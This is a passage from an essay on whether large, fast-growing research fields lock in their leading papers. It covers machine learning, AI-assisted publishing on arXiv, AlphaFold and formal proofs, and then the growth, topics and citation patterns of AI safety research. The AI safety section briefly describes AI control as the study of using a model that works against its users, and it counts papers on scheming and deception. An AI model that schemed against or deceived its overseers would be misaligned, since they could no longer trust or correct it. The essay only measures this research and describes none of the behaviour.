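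Machine learning is a counterexample to the strongest version of the claim, that a very large field can't change its main methods. Chu and Evans claimed only that change becomes less likely as fields grow, and their estimates suggest that the effect on one field would be small. At the rates they estimated, the eightfold growth of the five conferences would raise the rank correlation of the top fifty papers by about 0.08, and the eight years over which it happened would add about 0.05. A total increase of 0.13 would be hard to notice during an upheaval like the one after 2022.

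The speed of the changes fits Chu and Evans's prediction that papers enter a large field's canon suddenly. In five cases that Khanbayov and Kurban examined, including transformers and diffusion models, a topic took one to three years to go from its first appearance at scale to a surge across several conferences. However, Khanbayov and Kurban chose these topics because they had surged, and a topic's growth is not the same as one paper's rise in citations.

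If a stable canon and a sudden change both confirm the hypothesis, no field could count against it. But the 2021 argument also implies that new papers should rarely enter the canon, and that entries should become rarer per paper published. The useful test is therefore how often new papers enter the top fifty as the field grows, and how long they take. If more papers have entered each year in machine learning than in smaller fields, that would be evidence against the prediction of lower turnover, even if they entered suddenly.

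The simulation by Houssard and colleagues fits machine learning poorly because papers in it never become outdated. A researcher who can get better results with a transformer has a clear reason to stop using a recurrent network. A field's size may matter less where people can see that a newer method works better than an older one.

Machine learning may also keep changing because it keeps producing new specialties. Wu and colleagues summarise a study of 175 fields in which disruption was highest while a field was forming and fell as it matured. A specialty such as language models can grow until its leading papers become the leading papers of machine learning as a whole, even if the canons of older specialties barely change.

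### New methods within one paradigm

The philosopher Thomas Kuhn used "paradigm" to mean the methods and assumptions that researchers in a field share. Machine learning's paradigm may have changed less since 2017 than the list of topics suggests. Khanbayov and Kurban found that research was concentrating on fewer themes, most clearly at ACL, where the five largest topics took a growing share of papers. Work on older language tasks, such as identifying which of a word's meanings is intended, levelled off or declined.

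Their ten leading candidates for the next surge include reasoning, models that handle both text and images, models that look up documents before answering, and software agents. All of these build mainly on large language models. The list also includes state space models, an alternative to the transformer for long texts. The number of papers on them grew almost fourfold in a year but reached only 42 in 2025, or 0.2 percent of the total.

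A field can concentrate on fewer topics and still draw ideas from many sources. Li and colleagues found that AI subfields increasingly drew on other disciplines and relied less on their own earlier work. A translation specialist, a vision researcher and a biologist might all use transformers but ask different questions and cite different literatures.

The transformer has now lasted nine years, whereas only five passed between the ImageNet result and the transformer's introduction. It may have lasted because it works better than the alternatives, as Bradford's method did for many laboratories, or because companies and researchers have built so much around it that rivals are rarely tested fairly. Comparing it with state space models is one way to find out. If they matched transformers at the same cost on a wide range of tasks and researchers still ignored them, that would be evidence of ossification.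 Researchers would have good reason to keep using the transformer if state space models kept falling short.

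## AI tools, the number of papers and the range of topics

Fields have usually grown because more people joined them, so the number of readers rose along with the number of papers. AI tools could increase the number of papers without adding readers, by letting the same people write more. If a field's papers double while its researchers pass ideas on no faster than before, Adami and Chu's formula implies that an average idea that would have reached 11 people reaches only six.

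AI could also have the opposite effect, by helping people find papers they would have missed or by producing results on subjects nobody had time to study.

### Where the growth is

arXiv, the main preprint server for physics, mathematics and computer science, received 40,363 papers in September 2026. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) gives 20,569 for September 2024 and 9,869 for September 2016. September submissions doubled between 2016 and 2024 and nearly doubled again by 2026.

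Contaldi (2026) fitted a trend to the monthly paper counts and found two accelerations. The first began in mid-2022 and came from the growth of AI research. The number of papers outside computer science kept growing at its usual 8 percent a year until November 2025. The second acceleration began in December 2025, soon after companies released models that can carry out long research tasks with little supervision. From then until September 2026, the number of papers outside computer science averaged 17 percent above trend. Contaldi used such a model to collect the data, run the statistics and write a first draft of the study. This took under four hours, and Contaldi estimates that it would otherwise have taken at least a week.

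The table compares the first nine months of each year with the same months of the year before. Every row except the last leaves out papers also listed under computer science.

| Field | Growth in 2025 (%) | Growth in 2026 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 6 | 44 |
| Theoretical particle physics | 4 | 22 |
| Experimental particle physics | 14 | 11 |
| Quantitative biology | 20 | −3 |
| Computer science | 24 | 33 |

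Growth sped up most in fields where a person can finish a paper at a desk. The number of single-author papers also rose, by 70 percent in mathematics and by 44 percent in quantitative biology, although total output there fell. The counts don't show which papers involved AI, and another change affecting theoretical fields in early 2026 could have produced the same pattern, though Contaldi knows of no such change.

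The number of mathematics papers posted to arXiv rose from 3,945 in September 2025 to 8,203 in September 2026. About two-thirds of the growth came from a rise in the number of distinct authors, from 8,267 to 13,536, so a few people posting many papers can't explain it. For the same reason, Contaldi expects little from the limit of two new papers a month that arXiv imposed on each submitter in October. The limit had no visible effect in its first three weeks.

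The number of people who posted a paper that month was up by nearly two-thirds on a year earlier, but the number of mathematicians can't have grown that much. Most of the additional authors were probably already in the field and reading other people's work. If so, the number of new papers per reader nearly doubled.

This makes mathematics a good place to look for crowding. Comparing its branches would be more useful than tracking the yearly ranking of top papers, because at the rate Chu and Evans estimated, a doubling in field size would raise the rank correlation of the top fifty by only 0.03. Submissions in differential geometry nearly tripled, while those in numerical analysis rose by about 60 percent. If crowding matters, citations should be harder to come by for new papers in differential geometry over the next few years.

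Changes within teams could add to the problem. *LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work* (Bianchini and Coroama, 2026) examined statements of who did what in 117,211 *PLOS ONE* papers. After ChatGPT's release, fewer team members took part in each task than expected from earlier trends. Co-authors are often the first to carry an idea into other projects, so ideas might spread more slowly if fewer people work closely on each one.

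### Output per author

Researchers disagree about how much language models had already raised authors' output before 2026. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied 2.1 million preprints from January 2018 to June 2024. They built software to recognise abstracts that a language model had probably helped write, and assumed that authors started using language models in the month of their first such abstract. After that, these authors posted 36 percent more papers on arXiv than similar authors who had not started, 53 percent more on the biology server bioRxiv and 60 percent more on SSRN, a server for social science, law and the humanities. The increase was as high as 89 percent for authors with Asian names at Asian institutions, as one would expect if the tools mainly make it easier to write in a second language.

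Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026), in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models*, showed that this way of dating adoption produces an apparent rise in output even if the software flags papers at random. Suppose it flags one paper in four, and an author's output varies by chance around a steady average. The month before the first flag has no flagged papers, and such months have 25 percent fewer papers than normal on average. When output returns to normal, it seems to have risen by a third.

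They repeated the arXiv analysis with flags unrelated to AI. The table gives the average apparent rise in output, converted from logarithms.

| What counted as adoption | Apparent rise (%) |
|---|---|
| First abstract flagged by an AI detector | 43 |
| First abstract with a common word ("data", "paper" or "find") | 45 |
| First abstract flagged at random | 35 |
| First abstract flagged by the detector, before ChatGPT existed | 12 |

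The original team, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2026), replied in *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity*. They accept the effect is real but argue it is too small to explain their result. When they assigned flags at random, as often as the detector did, adopters' output still rose about 13 to 20 percent more than the random flags could explain. Their most cautious comparison gives a rise of 7 percent. They don't claim that AI caused any of the rise, because people with more to publish may also be quicker to take up writing tools.

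The smaller estimates fit the arXiv totals better. If a fifth of authors had raised their output by 7 to 20 percent, total submissions would have risen by only 1 to 4 percent, which would be hard to distinguish from ordinary growth. That would explain why Contaldi found no trace of chatbots outside computer science before late 2025.

*Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), which covers 1.1 million papers up to September 2024, reports that AI-modified text was more common in crowded research areas. At least in that period, AI may have added papers mostly in areas where readers already had too many.

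Good writing has also become a less useful sign of good research. Kusumegi and colleagues found that papers with more complex prose were more likely to reach a journal or conference if they showed no sign of AI help, but less likely to if they showed signs of it. Reviewers' scores at the machine-learning conference ICLR followed the same pattern. Kusumegi and colleagues suggest that editors may now rely more on authors' reputations and institutions. That would make overload worse for unknown researchers, because the remaining quick signals favour people who are already famous.

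### What AI users cite

In data up to mid-2024, Kusumegi and colleagues found that after authors adopted a language model, the work they cited was 0.38 years younger on average and about 2 percent less cited. They were also 12 percent more likely to cite books. These results suggest that language models do not recommend the canon to everyone, even though they learn from text that mentions famous papers far more often than obscure ones.

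These changes are small, and the papers may have fewer citations because they are younger and have had less time to collect them. Authors who use a model to polish their prose may also find references in the usual way.

The same team tested AI's effect on searching more directly. In February 2023, Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing. The team compared people who arrived at arXiv from Bing with people who arrived from Google, before and after the change, using records of 246 million views and downloads of papers. Bing users began to open books 26 percent more often, and the papers they opened were slightly newer and less cited. But the comparison covers all Bing users, including those who never tried the chatbot.

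An AI model connected to a search engine could widen the range of papers researchers read, even if the same model narrowed it when answering from memory. Without search, a model can only name papers from its training data, and the easiest to recall are probably those that many other papers mention. Search also lets it find newer papers, such as one posted last week. An experiment could measure the effect of search by removing the references from recent papers, asking a model to suggest replacements with and without search, and comparing how often other papers cite the suggestions and the originals. The papers compared would need to be the same age, since older papers have had longer to collect citations.

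### AI papers and the range of topics

The broadest evidence that AI narrows research comes from *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus* (2026), by Hao, Xu and colleagues, including James Evans. They examined 41.3 million papers published from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. They excluded computer science and mathematics, where many papers develop AI methods instead of applying them.

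To find papers that used AI, the researchers trained a language model called BERT on titles and abstracts. The first training examples came from eight AI journals and conferences, and a second round added other venues where the model had classed most papers as AI. On 1,320 papers labelled by twelve experts, the model had an F1 score of 0.875 out of 1, which combines the share of AI papers it found with the share of its finds that were correct. It identified 310,957 AI papers, or 0.75 percent of the total. The most common techniques were older ones, such as support vector machines and image-recognition networks, so the results are mainly about AI for analysing data and only slightly about chatbots.

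Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who did not, and received 4.84 times as many citations. They also took 7.3 years instead of 8.7 to lead their first project, which Hao and colleagues define as being a paper's last author.

Much of this gap could come from how the researchers identified AI users. In the career analysis, an AI user was anyone who had published at least one AI paper. If the comparison of output used the same rule, it would tend to count prolific scientists as AI users, because each additional paper is another chance to use AI. Suppose nine in ten scientists publish two papers each and the tenth publishes 20, and every paper has a 0.75 percent chance of using AI. The AI users would then average about 11 papers and everyone else 3.6, a ratio of about three, even though AI had no effect on anyone's output. Hao and colleagues report that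 the advantage remains among scientists with similar early careers, but people who start out alike can still differ greatly in how much they later publish. Smaller teams could explain the earlier promotions. AI papers have 2.0 junior scientists on average instead of 2.9, so each of them has a better chance of being last author.

To measure the range of topics, the team used software that turns a paper's title and abstract into a point in a 768-dimensional space, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They took 1,000 papers that used AI, all from one discipline, and measured the distance from the group's centre to the farthest paper. They repeated this 1,000 times and did the same for papers that didn't use AI. The typical distance was 4.63 percent shorter for papers that used AI, and these papers covered a narrower range of topics in all six disciplines and in more than 70 percent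 of about 200 subfields.

Hao and colleagues describe this as AI shrinking the range of topics that scientists study. But they compared AI papers with other papers, not science before and after AI. The total range would shrink only if scientists gave up other subjects to write AI papers, however similar those papers were to each other.

The AI papers were also bound to resemble one another in one respect, because the team chose them for mentioning AI in their titles and abstracts, and the software used the same text to calculate how close together they were. Papers chosen for mentioning electron microscopes would probably lie closer together too. Comparing the AI papers with papers that share some other method would show how much of the gap is specific to AI.

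The 22 percent fall in engagement between scientists is also a difference between AI papers and other papers. Hao and colleagues looked at all the papers that cite a given paper and measured engagement as the share of pairs in which one cites the other. If ten papers cite it, there are 45 pairs, and if one cites the other in nine of those pairs, engagement is 20 percent. The team interprets the lower engagement for AI papers as "lonely crowds" of researchers who gather around the same popular result without building on one another's work.

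Engagement also falls simply because a paper has more citations. If ten papers cite it and each cites an average of two of the others, engagement is 44 percent. With 20 such papers, it is 21 percent. AI papers receive nearly twice as many citations a year as other papers, and the formula doesn't correct for this. The papers that cite them also cover a slightly wider range of subjects, so their authors have less reason to cite one another. Bradford's protein method would probably score low too, because its users work on unrelated problems.

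The evidence on citation concentration is stronger. The Gini coefficient was 0.754 for AI papers and 0.690 for the rest, which means citations to AI papers were more concentrated. Kim and colleagues showed that when a study includes uncited papers, more citations per paper tend to lower the coefficient. If Hao and colleagues included uncited papers, the extra citations to AI papers should have lowered their coefficient, so the real difference may be larger.

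Hao and colleagues also found that AI was used more on topics with more available data, while a topic's popularity, earlier impact and funding made almost no difference. They say they can't fully establish cause and effect, but it is plausible that the data explains the difference, because a program that learns from examples is of little use where there are few. According to the University of Chicago, Evans has also warned that AI's efficiency could leave science relying on too few methods.

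### Predictions for unsolved proteins

AI can also supply data that a subject lacks. AlphaFold2, a program from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its amino acid sequence. Working out one structure by experiment can take years and cost $100,000, and biologists had solved only about 130,000 different structures since the 1970s. DeepMind released predictions for 365,000 proteins in July 2021, and a year later the total was more than 200 million.

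Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, used the release as a natural experiment. About 8 percent of the 546,646 proteins in their sample already had an experimental structure, so a prediction added little for these but gave new information about the rest. They counted papers about each protein from 2017 to 2024, excluding papers that reported structures. Before the release, research on the two groups had grown at similar rates. Afterwards, research on proteins without an experimental structure rose by 16 to 25 percent relative to the others, depending on how they counted papers about several proteins. By 2024 the relative rise was 35 to 40 percent.

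Tmem81 is one of these proteins. Nobody knew its structure or its role in reproduction. AlphaFold helped Andrea Pauli's laboratory hypothesise that Tmem81 joins two other sperm proteins to recognise a protein on the surface of zebrafish eggs, and the laboratory then confirmed this by experiment.

The percentages start from a low base, because solved proteins had 9 to 18 times as many papers each before the release. At those ratios, unsolved proteins made up 92 percent of the proteins but accounted for only 39 to 56 percent of the papers. A relative rise of 20 percent would add four or five percentage points to their share. This would be a substantial shift for a few years, but most of the old imbalance would remain.

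This is better evidence of cause and effect than the comparison of AI papers with other papers, because Hill and Stein follow the same proteins before and after a sudden change. By 2024, papers about unsolved proteins were also about 50 percent more likely to cite AlphaFold than papers about solved ones. However, early drug research showed no similar shift. Hill and Stein suggest that researchers first need to learn what these proteins do and whether they matter in disease.

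Both studies could be right, because they count different things and the tools differ. Hao and colleagues compare papers that use AI with papers that don't, while Hill and Stein count every paper about a protein, whether or not it used AI. A program that finds tumours in scans helps people who already have many scans, so it draws work towards subjects with plenty of data. AlphaFold also needed plenty of data to learn from, but its predictions extend to proteins whose structures nobody had solved, and its confidence scores were nearly the same for them as for solved ones. A tool that works well beyond the cases it learned from can make a neglected gene's protein easier to study, whereas a tool that works only on familiar cases gives researchers another reason to stay with them.

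Citations can become more concentrated even when the range of topics widens. The 2021 paper that introduced AlphaFold2 received more than 47,000 citations on Google Scholar within five years. Hill and Stein also cite research by Yu, who found that highly productive structural biologists were more likely to adopt AlphaFold and that the citation gap between researchers then widened. AlphaFold therefore directed attention to neglected proteins, but also to a single paper and to scientists who were already successful.

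### Mathematics in autumn 2026

Mathematicians can partly relieve overload in a way most other scientists can't, by writing proofs in a formal language such as Lean so that a computer can check every step. Readers then don't have to trust the author or spend months looking for mistakes.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematical problems. That is about 9 percent of the number of mathematics papers arXiv received in all of September. According to the Xena Project, about 45 percent came with proof code that a computer could check. Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day over a sign error, the kind of mistake a proof checker catches.

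A proof checker confirms that a conclusion follows from its assumptions. People still have to make sure that the formal statement matches the theorem they had in mind. The check also doesn't show whether the theorem is interesting or whether its proof contains an idea useful elsewhere. Even if a computer had verified all 722 manuscripts, a mathematician would have had time to read only a few.

Proof checking should therefore reduce overload but do little about crowding. It could help unknown authors, because a verified proof from a stranger is as reliable as one from a famous professor. But if nearly every new paper is correct, readers need some other way to choose among them. Famous open problems provide one, much as the ImageNet contest did in machine learning. People notice when somebody solves a well-known problem, but a new definition or theory may go unread for years because it doesn't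 settle a question they were already asking.

In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), Terence Tao and other Fields Medal winners objected to this focus on famous problems. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but argued that solutions are only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. On this view, counting solved problems, like counting papers, doesn't measure understanding. Mathematicians have to study a proof before it changes how they think, and producing proofs faster doesn't give them more time to do so. AI models could help by explaining proofs and picking out the new ideas in them. Which ideas spread would then depend partly on which papers the models recommend.

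## AI safety research

AI safety research aims to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, either by acting in ways their developers did not intend or by helping people who want to do harm. Researchers study, for example, how to train models to behave as intended and how to understand what happens inside them. The field has grown much faster than science as a whole, and faster than machine learning. If large numbers of papers make a field's leading papers harder to replace, the effect should become noticeable in AI safety within years instead of decades.

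### How large the field is

Two counts measure the field's growth at academic conferences. One covers the machine-learning conferences ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. The other, from *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026), adds seven more conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics. The table gives the number of safety papers in each count and their share of all accepted papers.

| Year | Three conferences | Ten conferences |
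|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 (0.3%) | |
| 2020 | 26 (0.7%) | 34 (0.5%) |
| 2023 | 101 (1.5%) | 160 (1.5%) |
| 2024 | 370 (4.2%) | 580 (4.0%) |
| 2025 | 744 (6.1%) | 1,282 (6.4%) |
| 2026 | 999 (8.3%), without NeurIPS | |

The shares agree closely, but the counts aren't independent, because both used a DeepSeek language model to read titles and abstracts and sorted papers into nearly the same four classes. The safety class covered work on highly capable systems that might be misused, pursue the wrong goals or escape human control. General reliability work, such as helping an image classifier cope with blurred photographs, went into a separate class.

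A broader definition of AI safety changes which papers count as part of the field. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) sorted papers from twelve conferences into safety and ethics, and counted robustness and uncertainty as safety. Silva and Oduro found 1,882 of these safety papers in their own data, but had classed only 27 percent as safety. Most of the others were in their classes for reliability and general machine learning. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviewed 383 papers published up to November 2023. The largest group dealt with noisy data and outliers, which the narrower definition leaves out.

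The conference counts also miss workshop papers, company reports, forum posts and preprints that no conference accepted. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh describe two forums, LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, as central places for discussing safety in some communities. It isn't clear how much this material would add, but it could change the figures greatly for some topics. For example, AI control is the study of how to use a model safely even if it is working against its users. At least two organisations specialise in it, but the three-conference count includes only nine papers on it in eight years.

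Staff numbers have grown more slowly than papers. About 300 full-time-equivalent researchers worked on technical AI safety in 2022, and about 600 in 2025. Policy, governance and other non-technical work employed about 100 people in 2022 and about 500 in 2025. These estimates are rough and cover only organisations known for safety work. The estimate for the Center for Human-Compatible AI is ten technical staff, for example, but someone who works there put the number at about 18.

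Between 2022 and 2025, technical staff at these organisations doubled, but safety papers at the three conferences rose from 48 to 744. Most of the additional papers probably came from people outside the organisations. Some may be work that researchers would once have labelled as something other than safety.

### A worked example from the 2021 curves

Based on the 2021 results, AI safety, with about 1,000 papers a year, should have a year-to-year rank correlation of roughly 0.25 for its fifty most-cited papers, so the ranking should still change a great deal. On Chu and Evans's line, the correlation reaches 0.74 at 100,000 papers a year. It would be about 0.5 at 10,000, which is halfway between 1,000 and 100,000 on a logarithmic scale.

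The field could reach 10,000 papers quickly. The number of safety papers accepted each year at the three conferences grew from 9 to 999 in seven years, or about tenfold every 3.4 years. At that rate, they would accept 10,000 safety papers a year by about 2030. But they accepted only 12,249 papers on all subjects in 2025, so growth at these conferences will probably slow before then, even if AI tools help authors write more.

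The estimate of a large rise, from 0.25 to 0.5, comes from comparing small subjects with large ones. The controlled estimate is a rise of 0.09 for tenfold growth, which would bring AI safety to only 0.34 at 10,000 papers a year. The passage of 3.4 years would add another 0.02.

These two small numbers make AI safety a useful field to study. Field size should contribute more than four times as much as time to stabilising its canon, whereas time should contribute more in a subject that grows at the pace of science as a whole. If the canon's stability barely changed during such rapid growth, that would be evidence against field size as a cause.

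The line can't describe the field's early years, because at 34 papers a year it gives a correlation of −0.11, which would mean that each year's ranking tended to reverse the previous year's.

### If the field is machine learning

AI safety isn't one of the Web of Science's subjects, and people outside the field also cite its papers. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) reports 13,000 citations for OpenAI's 2022 paper on training language models with human feedback. Silva and Oduro found 2,182 safety papers at the ten conferences from 2020 to 2025. Even if all of them cited the OpenAI paper, more than 10,000 of its citations came from other papers.

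The prediction changes a great deal if the relevant field is everything at the ten conferences, which it could be because safety researchers read machine-learning papers in general and machine-learning researchers read safety papers.

| | AI safety alone | All papers at the ten conferences |
|---|---|---|
| Papers in 2020 | 34 | 6,946 |
| Papers in 2025 | 1,282 | 20,160 |
| Growth | 38-fold | 2.9-fold |
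| Predicted correlation in 2025 | 0.28 | 0.57 |
| Predicted rise since 2020 from growth alone | 0.14 | 0.04 |

The predicted correlations come from the line across subjects, and the predicted rises come from the estimate of 0.09 for tenfold growth. AI safety's canon should still be loose but settling quickly if it is a separate field, whereas if it is part of machine learning, it should share a canon that is already fairly stable and settling slowly. If preprints, workshop papers and journal articles brought machine learning's total to 100,000 papers a year, the predicted correlation would be 0.74.

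On the second view, the growth of AI safety hardly matters. Removing all 1,282 safety papers from the 2025 total would lower the predicted correlation by less than 0.01. However, machine learning's leading methods have changed twice since 2012 despite the field's size, which is a reason to be cautious about this prediction.

The relevant field may also be narrower than AI safety. Someone who studies how language models represent facts might rarely read about attacks on chatbots. Silva and Oduro found 761 papers on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. That is about 127 a year, far too few for the 2021 line to give a useful prediction. Checking whether safety papers mostly cite each other or general machine learning could settle whether AI safety has its own canon or shares a broader one.

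### Topics

The two largest topics in the three-conference count are interpretability, with 657 papers, and alignment training (training models to behave as intended), with 457. Together they make up 48 percent of the 2,328 safety papers. Silva and Oduro found that interpretability, alignment training and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) made up 72 percent of their 2,182 papers across the ten conferences. Only 28 were mainly about control, scheming and deception, tests for dangerous capabilities, or biological risks. They point out that the field's public case for itself depends on catastrophic risks like these.

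A large share for a broad topic can make research look narrow, but it doesn't show that research has been narrowing. Interpretability includes many methods and questions, and dividing it into five topics would make the field look more varied. Both counts also give each paper one main topic, so a paper that trains a model not to deceive its users might count only as alignment training.

In Silva and Oduro's data, safety research became less concentrated in its largest topic. Interpretability and closely related work fell from 56 percent of safety papers in 2020 to 33 percent in 2025, while work on attacking, defending and constraining models grew. In the three-conference count, by contrast, adversarial robustness (resistance to inputs designed to fool a model) was the largest topic from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023.

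The two histories probably differ because the counts included different robustness research. Silva and Oduro counted such research on language models and agents but not on narrow image-recognition models, which much of the early work studied. The early percentages are also based on very few papers, since 56 percent of 34 is only 19. Because the rise of interpretability depends on what counts as safety research, it is weak evidence that the field replaces its leading topics.

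New topics are better evidence of openness. In the three-conference count, scheming and deception, monitoring, and tests for dangerous capabilities all started from almost nothing and now have 142 papers combined, though that is still only 6 percent of the total. Their growth shows that researchers can start new lines of work in a fast-growing field, but it doesn't show that any of these papers has joined the canon.

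### Authors and newcomers

Most of the field's growth has come from outside its established organisations. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers at the three conferences (56 percent) had a known link to a safety organisation or funder. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers with available text (16 percent) did. The search missed perhaps one link in ten, far too few to explain the fall. Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder, appears in the acknowledgements of 120 papers, about 5 percent of the safety papers. The next largest appears in ten.

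Newcomers could make the canon easier to change. In biomedical research, outsiders who entered a subfield after its leading scientist died brought in newer work and ideas from elsewhere. Chu and Evans's account suggests that newcomers would instead make the canon harder to change, because people whom reviewers don't know have the most reason to link their papers to famous ones. If 800 newcomers a year all cite the same ten papers, those papers become harder to displace.

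A few researchers seem at first to connect the field through co-authorship. Roytburg and Miller built a network of 4,564 safety and ethics researchers with at least two papers each, linking those who had written together. The best-connected 1 percent, about 46 people, were on 58 percent of the shortest chains of co-authors between safety and ethics researchers.

Much of that concentration would occur in any network where a few people have many co-authors. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the top 1 percent were still on 53 percent of the paths, so the division between safety and ethics explains only about five percentage points. When they rewired the links but kept each person's number of co-authors the same, the figure fell to 38 percent, so the real network depends unusually heavily on its best-connected members.

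They also found that the top 1 percent's share of the paths fell to zero after they removed the 100 best-connected authors, which they took as a sign of fragility. But the share also fell to zero in both randomised networks, so the result isn't specific to AI safety. More importantly for the 2021 hypothesis, co-authorship is different from citation, since groups that never write together can still cite the same famous papers, and close collaborators can cite new ones.

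### Citations to companies

The closest evidence on citations compares institutions. Strauss and colleagues examined 1,178 safety and reliability papers published between January 2020 and March 2025 by five AI companies and six American universities. They divided each paper's citations among institutions according to the number of authors from each. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for this work than any of the universities.

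The same pattern appears across all generative AI research, where company papers averaged 78 citations and university papers 22. After adjusting for topic, a company paper had about 4.5 times the odds of being in the most-cited 1 percent. The company average may be high partly because companies can choose which results to publish and often describe systems that many people already use.

These totals don't show whether the same papers lead every year. Because citations are so unequal, small errors in the data also matter. The 2022 paper on human feedback, which was missing from the totals, has 13,000 citations, more than the 8,127 that Strauss and colleagues credited to all of Anthropic's generative AI research.

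"Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research" argues that commercial incentives have drawn company research towards training and testing models before release and away from harms that appear in use. In its searches, 4 percent of company papers dealt with areas such as medicine, finance, misinformation or persuasion, and only 6 percent of university papers did. Commercial incentives can't easily explain why university researchers neglected these subjects almost as much, although companies do keep much of the data that outsiders would need to study them.

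### How to test for ossification

No published study seems to have measured canon turnover or changes in citation concentration in AI safety. The paper that reports the three-conference count lists citation networks as future work. A proper test would need the reference list of every safety paper since about 2020, including preprints.

Strauss and colleagues found that OpenAlex, the obvious data source, had no papers from Anthropic. Whoever ran the test would have to add company papers separately and merge the different versions of each work. They should also count citations to forum posts, which many databases ignore. Roytburg and Miller, for example, cite a post from the AI Alignment Forum.

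The test should select papers by their titles and abstracts, because selecting them for citing well-known safety papers would guarantee that the canon looked strong. It should then count citations from safety papers alone and, separately, from machine learning as a whole. *Whose fairness?* (2026), a study of research on AI bias, provides a model by counting both how often 692 papers cite one another and how often anyone cites them. Repeating the test with a broader definition of safety would show whether the result depends on the definition.

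Three yearly measures would be enough:

- the year-to-year rank correlation of the top fifty papers, for comparison with the figures that Chu and Evans posted;
- the number of papers that enter the top fifty, and how many of them are less than three years old;
- the share of citations that goes to the top 1 percent of papers.

The number of safety papers at the ten conferences grew eightfold between 2023 and 2025. Growth this fast makes it essential to correct for chance, because luck reorders a ranking less when citation counts are larger. If every paper's average citations also grew eightfold, a correlation of 0.5 between years would rise to 0.89 by the formula V / (V + M), even if nobody changed how they choose references.

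That rise of 0.39 is nearly five times the 0.08 that the controlled 2021 estimate predicts for eightfold growth. Drawing the same number of citing papers from each year, perhaps 150, and averaging over many draws would remove the effect.

Growth also keeps the literature young. Three-quarters of the safety papers in the three-conference count are from 2025 or 2026, so recent papers would often enter the top fifty even if authors strongly preferred famous work. High turnover in these years would therefore be weak evidence against the hypothesis.

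AI ethics would make a good comparison with AI safety. At the ten conferences, ethics grew roughly fourfold, from 318 papers in 2020 to 1,213 in 2025, while safety grew 38-fold to almost the same size. If the number of papers fixes a canon, the two fields should now have similar turnover. If the rate of growth matters, as in the simulation by Houssard and colleagues, AI safety should have the more stable canon. If time matters most, AI ethics should have the more stable canon, because its literature was already well established in 2020.

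AI safety research would count as ossified if the corrected rank correlation rose for several years, fewer recent papers entered the top fifty, and the change was larger in safety than in ethics. A growing share for the top 1 percent would not be enough. If recent papers kept entering the top fifty at the same rate after growth had slowed, the hypothesis would have failed in this field.

Comparing one pair of years would not be enough to test this. With fifty papers and a low correlation, the standard error (the typical variation from chance) is about 0.14, which is larger than the predicted effect of tenfold growth. Ranking 200 papers would reduce it to about 0.07, but the test would still need several years of data. It should also be repeated without benchmarks and standard training methods, the field's nearest equivalents to Bradford's protein method.

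### Growth and tractable problems

Some researchers already believe that the field has narrowed as it has grown, for reasons that have little to do with citations. The best-known argument is John Wentworth's LessWrong post *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024). Alignment is the part of AI safety concerned with giving AI systems the right goals. Wentworth compares most alignment researchers to a drunk man who looks for his keys under a streetlight because the light is better there, although he lost them in the park.

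Wentworth's main explanation is selection. One newcomer with a short grant might work on how to make a model reveal what it knows even when the evidence its trainers rely on is misleading. After a few months she would correctly conclude that she was getting nowhere, and change subject. Another newcomer with a short grant might work on debate, in which AI systems argue and a person judges between them. He would soon have some modest results, so he would continue and funders would keep supporting him. When this happens across a field, most people end up working on problems that produce results quickly. Wentworth accepts that those problems could still turn out to be the right ones.

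He adds that people flinch from a problem when they can't see where to start, then find reasons to work on an easier version. AI companies make this worse by adopting whichever theory of safety lets them keep building. He blames recruitment most of all. In his view, student clubs linked to effective altruism, a movement about doing the most good, brought in too many people without the technical background to make progress on the hardest problems. He would recruit people with roughly the knowledge of a postdoctoral physicist and encourage them to form a separate community.

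A commenter on LessWrong disputed the recruitment claim using figures from MATS, a training programme for safety researchers. According to these figures, only about 20 percent of participants in its last four or so rounds were undergraduates, and about half were working professionals. Fewer applicants came from student groups than from personal recommendations, social media or online courses. The figures cover only one programme, but Wentworth himself uses it as an example.

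Other critics defended the choice of tractable problems. One pointed out that theorists disagree about which problems are hard, so someone who refuses to change subject may spend years on a problem that doesn't matter. Another thought the field began to learn from evidence when it moved from abstract theory to experiments on real models. These replies weaken the idea that easy problems are a distraction, but the critics didn't dispute that grants reward visible results. One researcher in the same discussion wrote that short grants had kept them pursuing publications for longer than was useful.

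The researcher Leo Gao compared alignment with the development of AI itself. Larger neural networks kept improving for years while sceptics dismissed them as shallow pattern-matching that avoided the real problem of understanding language. Wentworth answered that every field has plenty of poor work, but in alignment the poor work is what spreads. Gao replied that popularity had been a bad guide in AI too. Many academics disliked the language model GPT-2, and an important paper on how performance improves with scale went almost unnoticed at first. If he remembers correctly, a paper can recover from early neglect even in a very large field, provided later results prove its value.

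Topic counts give Wentworth some support. Agent foundations, the mathematical study of what it means for a system to have goals and make decisions, fell from 18 percent of safety papers in 2020 to less than 1 percent in 2025, according to Silva and Oduro. The number of agent foundations papers rose from six to about eight, so almost none of the field's growth went to the subject. One commenter suggested instead that the share fell because the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which pioneered this approach, had publicly despaired of success and convinced others that the approach was hopeless.

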